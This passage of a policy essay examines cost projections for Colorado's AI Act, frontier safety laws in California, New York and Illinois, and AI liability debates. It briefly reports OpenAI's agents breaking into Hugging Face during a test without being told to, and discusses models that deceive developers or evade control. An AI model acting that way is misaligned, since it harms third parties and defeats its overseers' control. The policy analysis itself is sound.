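Young and colleagues call the 1 percent "highly conservative", and their own report allows a rough check. In a separate calculation they estimated what the Act would add to the cost of human-resources technology across all employers, which came to at most $99.4 million a year. Feeding that sum into REMI cost Colorado 1,480 jobs and $171 million of GDP in 2030. If the model responds in proportion, the six-sector scenario corresponds to extra costs of about

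$99.4 million × (40,000 ÷ 1,480) ≈ $2.7 billion a year,

or $2.3 billion if the comparison uses GDP. A conservative assumption about paperwork would have to be much smaller than that, as California's figures below suggest. The authors would answer that they meant more than paperwork, since firms might also give up useful tools or adopt them later. That is a real cost, but they didn't estimate how many firms would do it.

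The report's projection for AI developers is weaker still. It starts from a study of Europe's general data-protection law, which found at least a 17 percent fall in venture-capital deals and a 39.6 percent fall in the money raised per deal. Applying the larger figure to Colorado's venture capital gives a loss of 764 jobs and $143 million of GDP in 2030. The report then applies roughly the same 40 percent to the growth of the entire technology sector, which makes up a fifth of Colorado's economy, and this raises the loss to 30,359 jobs and $5.5 billion. A fall in venture funding is not the same as a fall in the sector's growth, and the report connects the two only by stating that the first estimate is "just the tip of the iceberg". After the Act was gone, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2026) nonetheless repeated the larger figures as the losses the Act had risked.

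### The national projection

In November 2025, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce extended the Colorado numbers to the country. They estimated that if every state had Colorado's requirements, small businesses' investment in AI could slow by 0.17 percent, with a possible loss of 92,000 jobs. They also estimated that the country could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030, because the Common Sense Institute "also projects a 1% decline in productivity" from the Act.

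The institute projected no such decline. Young and colleagues took the number from a study of Florida by the James Madison Institute, a think tank in that state, and described it as "based solely on an empirical assumption". The think tank wrote, "we assumed that businesses would become 1% less efficient". It also assumed that workers would become less productive, high earners most of all. It ran both assumptions through an open-source model of the economy and projected a loss of $38 billion a year for Florida, nearly 2 percent of the state's output. Young and colleagues used the assumption about Florida as an illustration for Colorado, and the Chamber then reported it as a finding and applied it to the United States.

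Even if the Chamber's GDP figure is right, it is small next to the economy. CBO expects GDP of about $36.4 trillion in 2030, so the loss would be

$53.7 billion ÷ $36.4 trillion ≈ 0.15 percent,

or a little over two weeks of growth at the pace in that forecast. A permanent loss of $50 billion a year would be a poor return on a badly written law, but it would not cost the country its economic lead over anyone.

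The figures are also hard to reconcile. A 1 percent fall in productivity throughout the economy would normally reduce GDP by something like 1 percent, about seven times what the Chamber reports. Losing 713,000 of the country's roughly 160 million jobs is a loss of more than 0.4 percent. If jobs fall by 0.4 percent and GDP by only 0.15 percent, output per remaining worker rises, even though the scenario assumes that productivity falls. Differences in how the model counts jobs and prices may explain part of this, but Crenshaw and Richards don't say whether they do.

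The Chamber's smaller number is harder to believe. If each lost job corresponds to only $50,000 of lost investment, an assumption that favors the Chamber, then losing 92,000 jobs means $4.6 billion less investment. For that to be 0.17 percent of what small businesses invest in AI, they would have to be investing $2.7 trillion, about 7 percent of GDP. The 0.17 percent may describe something other than what the sentence says, but the Chamber doesn't show how it calculated the figure.

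### What California expected its rules to cost

California is a better guide to costs, because the state had to estimate them before making similar rules under its consumer privacy law. Its economists put the first-year cost at $207 million for risk assessments and $835 million for the rules on automated decisions. Rinehart's analysis for AEI, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), explains how they calculated these figures.

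They counted 52,326 businesses covered by the privacy law but did not know how many would fall under the new rules, so they averaged three cases: a quarter of them, half and all. That gives about 30,500 firms. Industry contacts suggested that a risk assessment would take 120 hours, which the economists priced at $56.40 an hour. For automated decisions they relied on their own judgment and assumed 240 to 360 hours of programming at $91.14. Using the middle of that range reproduces both official figures:

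30,524 × 120 × $56.40 ≈ $207 million

30,524 × 300 × $91.14 ≈ $835 million.

They expected later years to cost 15 to 30 percent as much, or $156 million to $312 million a year for the two rules together.

Rinehart thinks this estimate is too low. He argues that it should assume that every covered business complies and that small firms hire outside specialists at market rates, such as $148 an hour for a cybersecurity consultant. His first objection is reasonable if the rules do reach everyone, and it raises the first-year total from about $1 billion to about $1.8 billion. The second is reasonable for small firms but not for a large company with its own lawyers and programmers. Rinehart prefers the version with full compliance and official wages, for which he puts the ten-year cost, in today's money, at $8 billion to $12 billion for risk assessments and $31 billion to $49 billion for automated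 decisions.

Those totals appear to be ten times too large. If all 52,326 businesses complied, the rule on automated decisions would cost $1.43 billion in the first year and at most 30 percent of that, or $430 million, in each of the next nine. That adds up to at most $5.3 billion before discounting. His version of the official numbers contains the same error. It gives a total of $28 billion for $835 million in the first year and $250 million in each of the next nine, which add up to $3.1 billion. With the error corrected, his preferred estimate for both rules is about $4 billion to $6 billion over ten years. The error does not affect his figures for individual firms.

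Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours while acting as a compliance officer. For automated decisions, Claude and Grok gave ranges between 450 and 730 hours, above the official maximum of 360, while ChatGPT's range was 80 to 300. The exercise mostly shows that chatbots' estimates of compliance hours vary, and Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic".

Both calculations predate California's final rules. By November 2025 Crenshaw and Richards put the cost of the rule on algorithms at "over half a billion dollars", which is less than the official $835 million. They don't say what period their figure covers, so the two figures may not be comparable.

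The Colorado projection seems far from conservative. The burden that Young and colleagues in effect assumed, between $2.3 billion and $2.7 billion a year, is more than twice California's estimate for its most expensive year and at least seven times its estimate for any later year, even though California has a much larger economy. Colorado's Act did reach smaller firms than California's rules do, and California's estimates leave out tools that firms might abandon, but those differences would have to be very large to account for the gap.

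### Small firms and the reported exodus

The critics are right that the costs would fall unevenly, and showing this doesn't require a model of the whole economy. Based on the official figures for hours and wages, a business subject to both California rules would spend between $28,600 and $39,600 in the first year. That is a negligible expense for a national bank, but it could equal much of one employee's salary at a firm with 15 employees. Colorado's Act had exceptions for small deployers, but Polis called them narrow.

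The US Chamber also relies on a survey. Crenshaw and Richards report that 65 percent of small businesses were concerned about rising litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. Faced with rules like Colorado's and California's, a third said they would scale down their use of AI, and another fifth said they would be less likely to use it at all. The article doesn't reproduce the questions, but anyone asked about "conflicting" laws and "rising" costs would learn from the question that the laws conflict and that costs will rise, and most people would say that worried them. The answers about scaling down are predictions, mostly by people who had not had to comply with such a law. The Chamber adds that 82 percent of small firms using AI took on more workers in the previous year, but growing firms may be more likely to buy new tools.

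Crenshaw and Richards describe a coffee shop owner who hesitates to use AI to expand into other states, and they suggest that the 29.2 million small businesses outside California face the cost of its rules, nearly $16,000 a year. California's economists counted only 52,326 covered businesses of any size, so nearly all coffee shops would owe nothing. Colorado's Act would have had little effect on the same owner unless she used AI to choose her staff.

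Businesses may also have reacted to the Act before it applied to them. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* notes that many in the industry expected technology companies to avoid Colorado. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce cites its own foundation's 2026 report, which found that the Act had helped cause a "tech-exodus", as companies of all sizes reconsidered plans to invest in the state. This could be true even though the Act never took effect, because firms choose locations years ahead and the law's start date and contents kept changing. But companies also leave Colorado over taxes, rents and interest rates, and the Chamber, which had opposed the law, is not a neutral judge of their reasons. A convincing test would compare hiring and investment in Colorado with those in similar states before and after May 2024. Even if companies did leave, the US lead in AI would be unchanged if they moved to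 another state, such as Texas.

### Lenders, landlords and laboratories

Nearly all the projected losses come from firms that use AI, such as hospitals, landlords and banks. Young and colleagues say that outside employment practices most industries would feel little or no effect, and their estimate for developers concerns start-ups in Colorado. Neither they nor the Chamber estimate any delay to a frontier model. xAI sued as a developer, so at least one leading laboratory thought the Act could apply to it. But the working group's March 2026 draft, according to Cooley, excluded general-purpose technology that provides information or recommendations. That would have exempted most of what a chatbot does.

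Any damage to American leadership would therefore have come from slower adoption, which costs 0.15 percent of GDP by the Chamber's own national figure. That is still an avoidable loss, since legislators dropped the most expensive duties within two years.

The Act does not support the disaster warning either, because the eight areas it covered do not include cyberattacks, biological weapons or infrastructure failures. A laboratory would not have broken the Act merely because its model helped someone shut down a power grid. The Act's supporters wanted to protect people from unfair refusals, a benefit that Young and colleagues mostly left out of their calculations. Congress could preempt every law like Colorado's without making a catastrophe more likely. The cost the Act would have imposed on a Denver hospital is also a poor guide to the cost of a law that requires a few rich laboratories to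 guard against disasters.

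## State safety laws for frontier developers

Three states now require a few wealthy AI labs to plan for disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in the summer of 2026. The laws target the companies whose models give the United States its lead, so if state safety mandates are setting the country back by months, the delay should be easiest to find at these companies.

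### The vetoed forerunner

California's first attempt was much stricter. In 2024 the legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares the bill with later ones. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train, along with some cheaper models that developers had adapted from existing ones. Developers would have needed a way to fully shut down a model and all its copies. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that companies running large computing clusters would also have had to check their customers' identities and be able to cut off anyone training an advanced model. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the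 time.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In the passage of his veto message that CSIS quotes, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Accelerationists objected instead that the bill was too strict.

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, still covers only the largest models. It became the first frontier safety law in the country, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Legislators had already weakened it to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection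 Committee. New York also weakened its bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act omits outside audits and whistleblower protections and sets lower fines than the original proposal. Hochul signed the final wording on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

All three state legislatures that have acted since SB 1047 left out its shutdown requirement. It was reasonable to fear that a state might impose one, because SB 1047 needed only the governor's signature to become law.

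### Which companies the laws cover

The three laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained one or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

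Smaller frontier developers have only light duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must write and follow a safety plan, and the main fines in New York and Illinois also apply only to them.

Few companies qualify, though nobody outside the industry knows exactly how many. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counts only three models above the computing threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. That count is probably too low, because laboratories rarely publish how much computing they use. *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by three executives of the AI governance company Trustible, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as examples of companies that qualify.

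New York's law also reaches foreign companies, since it applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated in the state. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, so it would owe the same duties as OpenAI if it offered a large enough model there, though the state would find it harder to collect a fine from Alibaba.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

All three legislatures adopted the same definition almost word for word. The thresholds of harm are the same as in the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must do one of the following:

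- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already publicly available in similar form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage in New York, or in the version of the Illinois bill that the Senate passed.

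This definition excludes some serious disasters. If a criminal group used a model to black out a city and its members directed each step, the attack would not qualify under the second item because there would be human oversight. CNAS's warning includes AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure, so the laws are narrower than the warning people use to defend them. An accelerationist might welcome this, since the laws don't require a company to plan for every crime a customer might commit.

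### What large developers must do

The central duty is to publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The company must explain how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what precautions it then takes, and how it uses outside testers. It must also explain how it would respond to an incident and how it guards against theft of unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The company must review the plan every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

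A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new model. It can do so in a system card, the technical document that laboratories often publish with a model. Normally every three months, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

The laws require a developer to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

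OpenAI would generally have no duty to tell California that Chinese spies had copied its best model unless the theft caused death or injury. Yet such a theft could reduce the American lead more than any paperwork. The laws help mainly by requiring companies to explain how they guard their model weights, a safety rule that directly protects the lead.

The laws differ mostly in their deadlines and in Illinois's audits, as the table shows.

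| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Statement of ownership and contacts | Not required | Every two years | Every year, from January 2027 |
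| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the reporting deadline at 72 hours, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same figure, but CSIS gives 15 days. The figures for Illinois's fines come from the text the General Assembly published after the Senate vote.

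### What compliance costs

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Will Rinehart of AEI asked leading language models to read New York's RAISE bill as it stood in June 2025 and estimate how many hours a frontier company would need to comply. The models' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. Rinehart's estimates for California's privacy rules were ten times too high in total.

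These figures are guesses by chatbots, and Rinehart himself takes their wide range as a sign of uncertainty. New York also changed the bill afterwards. But the top of the range is useful as a generous estimate of the paperwork. If every hour cost $1,000, the price of an expensive lawyer, the first year would come to

2,810 × $1,000 ≈ $2.8 million,

or about 0.6 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which the strictest duties begin. The most expensive later year would cost $1.6 million, or 0.3 percent. At $148 an hour, the consultant's rate that Rinehart used for California, the first year would cost about $416,000.

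Paperwork could matter more as a delay than as an expense. Ten people working full-time would need about seven weeks to complete 2,810 hours of it. In the worst case, a company that started only after its model was ready and released nothing until the work was done would lose those seven weeks once, a real loss against a lead of roughly seven months. But a company can write most of its framework while it trains the model and reuse the framework for the next model.

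Major developers were also already doing some of this work. The New York and California legislatures both noted that these companies published safety frameworks voluntarily. But CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. A mandate should therefore cost the careful companies little and cost more for the others, whose testing would improve.

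### The power to stop a release

The best objection to this calculation is that hours are the wrong measure. A company could handle the paperwork easily and still lose months if the state could block its model, or if the law was so vague that its lawyers told it to wait.

The June 2025 bill did raise this problem. It would have prohibited a company from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk. Rinehart put the fines at 5 percent of a model's computing costs for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones, or $5 million and $15 million for a model with $100 million in computing costs. No lawyer could have said with confidence in advance when a model's risk became unreasonable, so a cautious company might have held back a model that was safe enough. Rinehart also raised a weaker objection, asking why a company that had passed an independent audit should face a separate test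 of reasonableness. One answer is that an auditor might check only whether the company had followed its plan, not whether the plan was good.

New York dropped the prohibition from the final act, and neither California nor Illinois has an equivalent. A remaining provision in New York and Illinois resembles a license. Under New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement lists only the company's names, offices, major owners and contacts, and the act gives the state no power to reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, so a developer that skipped the filing for a year could owe $365,000 plus any unpaid fees.

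A state could still delay a model's release by enforcing a company's own promises. If a company must follow its published framework, and has promised there to withhold a model until certain precautions are ready, it could be fined for releasing the model early to beat a competitor. Under all three laws, however, the company writes the framework and can amend it as long as it publishes its reasons. Accelerationists therefore have less to fear from a framework than from a standard the state writes, while safety advocates have reason to worry that companies will write promises too vague to break easily.

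New York's act grants the most open-ended power of the three laws. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to carry out the act and may consider additional reporting requirements. The office could require much more paperwork than the text suggests, although the act does not mention any power to approve or suspend models. California's legislators removed a comparable source of uncertainty when they dropped the attorney general's power to change the law's scope.

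Illinois's audits will be a heavier burden than any requirement in the other two states. From 2028, an independent firm with no financial stake in the developer must check each year whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and disclosure rules. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audits could take a lot of staff time, but the auditor reviews compliance across the year and does not have to approve each model before release.

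The fines are too small to force a delay by themselves. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million, the maximum fine, in about five hours. An early release would often be worth more than that, though the company might still care about a lawsuit or bad publicity. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits over violations, while California has no similar bar and lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation.

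Rinehart's broader argument against these laws is that the danger lies more in access to the materials for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons than in AI models. Controls on materials would help against those weapons, but they would do nothing about a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, the other two parts of the definition. He also argues that the market is ahead of the law because laboratories now rely on filters and monitoring outside the model. The enacted laws allow for this, since a company can describe those filters in its framework.

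### Whether fifty laws would diverge

Even a light law could become expensive if every state passed its own. If all 50 did, and each law required 2,810 hours of separate work at $1,000 an hour, the first-year compliance cost would be about $140 million. That is 28 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 2.8 percent for one with $5 billion in revenue. This is the strongest version of the patchwork argument for frontier laws, and it depends on whether each law would require separate work.

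So far, the California, New York and Illinois laws share their definitions and most of their duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) ranks mandatory audits as the most significant difference between Illinois and the other two states. A company that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and one framework can satisfy all three states. The extra work is mainly Illinois's audits, the ownership statements for New York and Illinois, and sending similar documents to three offices. Trustible's executives expect more states to copy the early laws, which could soon create a de facto standard. Their company sells help with AI governance and stands to gain as such laws spread, but the shared definitions support their prediction.

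New York's office may let companies meet its incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, as long as they send the state a copy. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own act if those rules include comparable audits. Congress has not enacted such rules, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced these state provisions. California and Illinois also preempt local rules by barring their cities and counties from regulating frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk or frontier models.

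The objection that state laws could diverge in the future still has some force. CSIS describes a Massachusetts bill with the same thresholds and a Michigan bill with different ones. The Michigan bill would require audits and would cover models that cost over $5 million in computing if the developer had spent more than $100 million on models in the past year. It could therefore cover companies below the $500 million revenue threshold. A firm that followed the Illinois rules everywhere might still not meet Michigan's requirements. Congress would have a better case for preempting frontier laws if states began writing different definitions, because preparing separate reports would cost companies far more than sending the same report to separate addresses.

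### Where the companies stood

OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some, and then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature's final vote. OpenAI did not endorse it and pressed for a national approach. Meta described the law as a positive step after Newsom signed it. Andreessen Horowitz remained critical because SB 53 regulates how companies develop AI. Leading the Future, a political group the firm helps finance, later campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE bill, when he ran for Congress.

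OpenAI and Anthropic then supported Illinois's SB 315, the only one of the three laws with mandatory audits. The Daily Herald reported that the bill passed the state House unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

Two leading laboratories supported SB 315, so they probably did not expect it to make them lose the race with China. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture fits these laws badly, because the strictest duties apply to OpenAI and Anthropic but not to smaller rivals until their revenue passes $500 million. Andreessen Horowitz's preference for punishing harmful uses is harder to dismiss, because it would spare start-ups the cost of complying with these duties as they grow. But if a model escapes control, there may be no user to punish.

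### Since SB 53 took effect

Of the three states, only California had a framework requirement in force during 2026. No fine or lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have become public, and no laboratory appears to have blamed a state law for delaying a training run or release. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work that year after incidents involving their own systems, not on a state's orders.

The lack of a documented delay is moderately good evidence against the regulation reply. Trade associations and the White House have been looking for examples of harm from state laws, and a delayed frontier model would be the best one they could find, although a company might keep quiet about a release its lawyers had postponed. The record covers only one law for less than a year, and does not yet cover New York's rules or Illinois's audits.

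The same record can't show that SB 53 has made anyone safer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without audits, California must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to catch violations. The group, led by Brad Carson, wants stronger rules, but its point is correct, since a law that has little effect would also cause no delay. Incident reports sent to California are also exempt from its public-records law, so outsiders cannot count them. New York's office does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until January 2028, and Illinois's agency until January 2029.

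## Liability for harm done by AI

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, while frontier safety laws set requirements beforehand. Supporters of liability hope that the prospect of paying will make companies careful. According to the regulation reply, liability is one of the things that slow American firms. In September 2026, though, some prominent opponents of AI regulation began to cite liability as the reason the country needed no approval process for new models.

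### Negligence and product liability

Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care. *Panel*, Keith's (2026) account of an October discussion at the Congressional Internet Caucus, lists the usual elements of a negligence claim: the company owed a duty of care, it failed to take reasonable precautions, and this failure caused the claimant an injury the law recognizes. American judges often decide what was reasonable using Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, under which a company is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. In a small Canadian case from 2024, the chatbot on Air Canada's website had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed, found that the airline had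 not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812.

Product liability covers products that were built wrongly, designed dangerously, or sold with too little warning. Under strict liability the company pays even if it was careful, but in design cases many states require the claimant to show that a safer design was available, so the reasonableness of the design still matters. American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) describes a suit that tests the question, brought against xAI by a woman who alleges that its chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images. She claims all three kinds of defect and negligence.

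### The case against liability

Critics worry first about the size of the damages, since a legislature can cap a fine but a jury's award usually has no fixed ceiling. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let people sue over emotional distress and the "distortion of a person's behavior". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that this bill and another of Hawley's would consume time and money that companies could spend on keeping America ahead. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft that would add financial and reputational harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). A developer with hundreds of millions of users cannot easily predict how many might bring such claims. In August Meta agreed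 to pay up to $18 billion to settle a suit in which California and 28 other states accused it of designing features to addict children (Associated Press' *California Governor Signs Laws Aimed at Protecting Kids From Social Media* (2026)). That case was about social media, but $18 billion is 6,000 times the highest fine per violation in any state's frontier safety law.

Injury law is also mostly state law, so a national company faces fifty sets of courts. When states set different reporting deadlines, the company can meet the shortest one everywhere, but it cannot comply with a verdict before a court issues it. On 28 September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a state court to temporarily block OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures that an outside group had approved. *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, a New York Times article carried in The Indian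 Express, reports that over the next three days a California nonprofit sued OpenAI over the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, a federal investigation became public, and California's attorney general disclosed a subpoena. The Florida request is the best evidence for this part of the reply. If the judge granted it, one state court would impose the kind of pre-approval that Sacks calls ruinous, without a vote by any legislature.

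Class actions add to the exposure by combining thousands of claims that would be too small to bring alone. Without them, a company could do a little harm to many people and pay nothing. But a large enough class can push a company to settle a weak claim because losing at trial would cost too much. The AI LEAD Act would let individuals, classes, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue.

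The last objection is that developers would pay for what their users do. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compared this to charging a carmaker when robbers use its car to get away, and warned of a "chilling effect" during a race with China. The woman suing xAI has indeed named only the company, not the users who asked for the images. The comparison works when a user orders a model to break the law, but not for the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's own agents carried out during a test without anyone telling them to.

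RedState was criticizing a bill that Hawley was preparing with Senator Chris Murphy, and the version the senators announced is narrower than the carmaker comparison suggests. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and still failed to add reasonable safeguards. A carmaker that knew its cars sometimes drove off on their own would already face liability under ordinary law.

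None of these critics estimates how many months liability would set the United States back. Liability does not make a company wait for permission, so any delay would come from legal spending and caution about what to release. A better argument for the reply, which its supporters seldom make, is that American laboratories with closed models face claims that their Chinese rivals mostly escape, even when the victims are American. Experts told the Times that liability is less clear for open models, which other people can change. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open, and an American court would struggle to collect from Moonshot in any case. The disadvantage is only partial, because an American business that uses a Chinese model can still be liable for the harm, and may prefer a supplier that a court can reach.

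### Sacks's post and the White House framework

In the March 2026 framework, the White House wrote that states should not penalize AI developers when third parties use their products unlawfully (Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*). Six months later Amodei called on companies to "pace the frontier", meaning slow down developing the most powerful models, and Altman agreed. Sacks, who by then chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers, answered them on 13 September.

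David Sacks wrote that the AI labs should slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but should stop pretending to need "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability" (The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside*). In another passage he told them, "You face massive product-liability exposure if your products enable a truly damaging cyberattack" (The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*). He added that the market already punishes models that behave in unpredictable or unauthorized ways. Two days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety "is that the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

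These statements are hard to square with the framework. If a product "enables" a cyberattack, the attack itself is usually a third party's unlawful conduct. Most injury law is state law, so the March proposal could remove the liability that Sacks relies on. The positions are consistent if "penalize" means only fines and prosecutions, leaving victims free to sue. The White House said that states should keep enforcing general fraud and consumer protection laws, but in the same document it warned against open-ended liability, which suggests that "penalize" has a broader meaning.

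Sacks also assumed that an approval process would replace liability, but Congress can keep both. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that a patient could sue a drugmaker over a warning label that federal regulators had approved. A year earlier it had blocked similar suits over certain medical devices, because Congress had put a preemption clause in the law on devices. Whether approval of an AI model protected its developer from lawsuits would depend on what Congress wrote.

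Bessent went further than Sacks and said that the laboratories were asking for an exemption from liability. FedScoop describes Amodei's request as a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sacks treated this as a request to suspend antitrust law. An antitrust waiver would let competitors talk to each other, but it would not shield them from liability to people their models injure. Bessent's charge fits OpenAI better, since the company had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for AI harms.

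Customers are a weaker check than Sacks implied. They have good reason to leave a supplier whose model harms them, but little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to harm strangers. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked it. Suppliers can also shift losses onto their customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that a major AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms cannot stop an injured outsider from suing the provider, but they discourage suits by customers, who are often the first to notice a fault. Blackburn's draft would make such terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limited liability.

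Within a month, the administration itself was asking for more than liability. On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delay (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

### Old law and new duties

An accelerationist can consistently rely on general liability law while opposing new duties written for AI. Negligence law applies to toymakers, airlines and laboratories alike. Someone can accept that and still oppose the AI LEAD Act, the Hawley–Murphy bill, or a draft Trahan released in October that would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Lina Khan, who ran the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and favors tougher enforcement, also starts from existing law, saying there is "no AI exemption from laws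 already on the books".

This position depends on what existing law covers. Stanciuc, summarizing a Bloomberg report, notes that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acted on its own. According to Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, an agent could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Negligence law has a similar gap, because courts ask whether the company could have foreseen the harm. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told the Times that foreseeability would be hard to show when a model does something harmful for the first time. That gap should narrow with experience. After July 2026, no laboratory can easily claim that an agent breaking out of a test was unforeseeable. The Times reported that OpenAI employees had raised concerns about the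 security of the company's tests before then.

The 2025 moratorium is a good test of whether supporters of the reply meant to keep the old law. Opponents reprinted an early House text in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*. The text barred states from imposing "civil liability", among other things, on AI, with an exception for a "generally applicable law" that treated AI the same way as other systems "that provide comparable functions". The drafters apparently tried to make the same distinction between general law and AI-specific duties.

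The wording did not reliably protect liability law. Opponents pointed out that AI usually takes over work from a person, so there may be no comparable system. Malpractice law covers doctors, for example, and a court could conclude that no ordinary machine does what a medical chatbot does. The definition of AI was also so broad that it would cover most software a judge might use for comparison. The drafters also joined the exceptions with "and". Read strictly, this meant a law had to meet every condition to survive, including that its main purpose be to help the deployment of AI, which is not the purpose of negligence law.

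The opponents went too far in concluding that the exception saved nothing. Courts are usually reluctant to assume that Congress meant to leave injured people without a remedy, and a judge could have read the "and" as joining items in an ordinary list. Still, supporters of that text could not have been sure it would preserve the liability that Sacks now relies on. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 is much clearer because it expressly preserves general state laws.

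### Harms larger than the company

Even if every old law stays in force, liability works poorly for the largest harms. The economist Steven Shavell explained why in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company cannot pay more than it is worth, so it has no financial reason to care about damage beyond that point. If a disaster has probability *p* and would do harm *H*, and the company is worth *W*, the company expects to pay only

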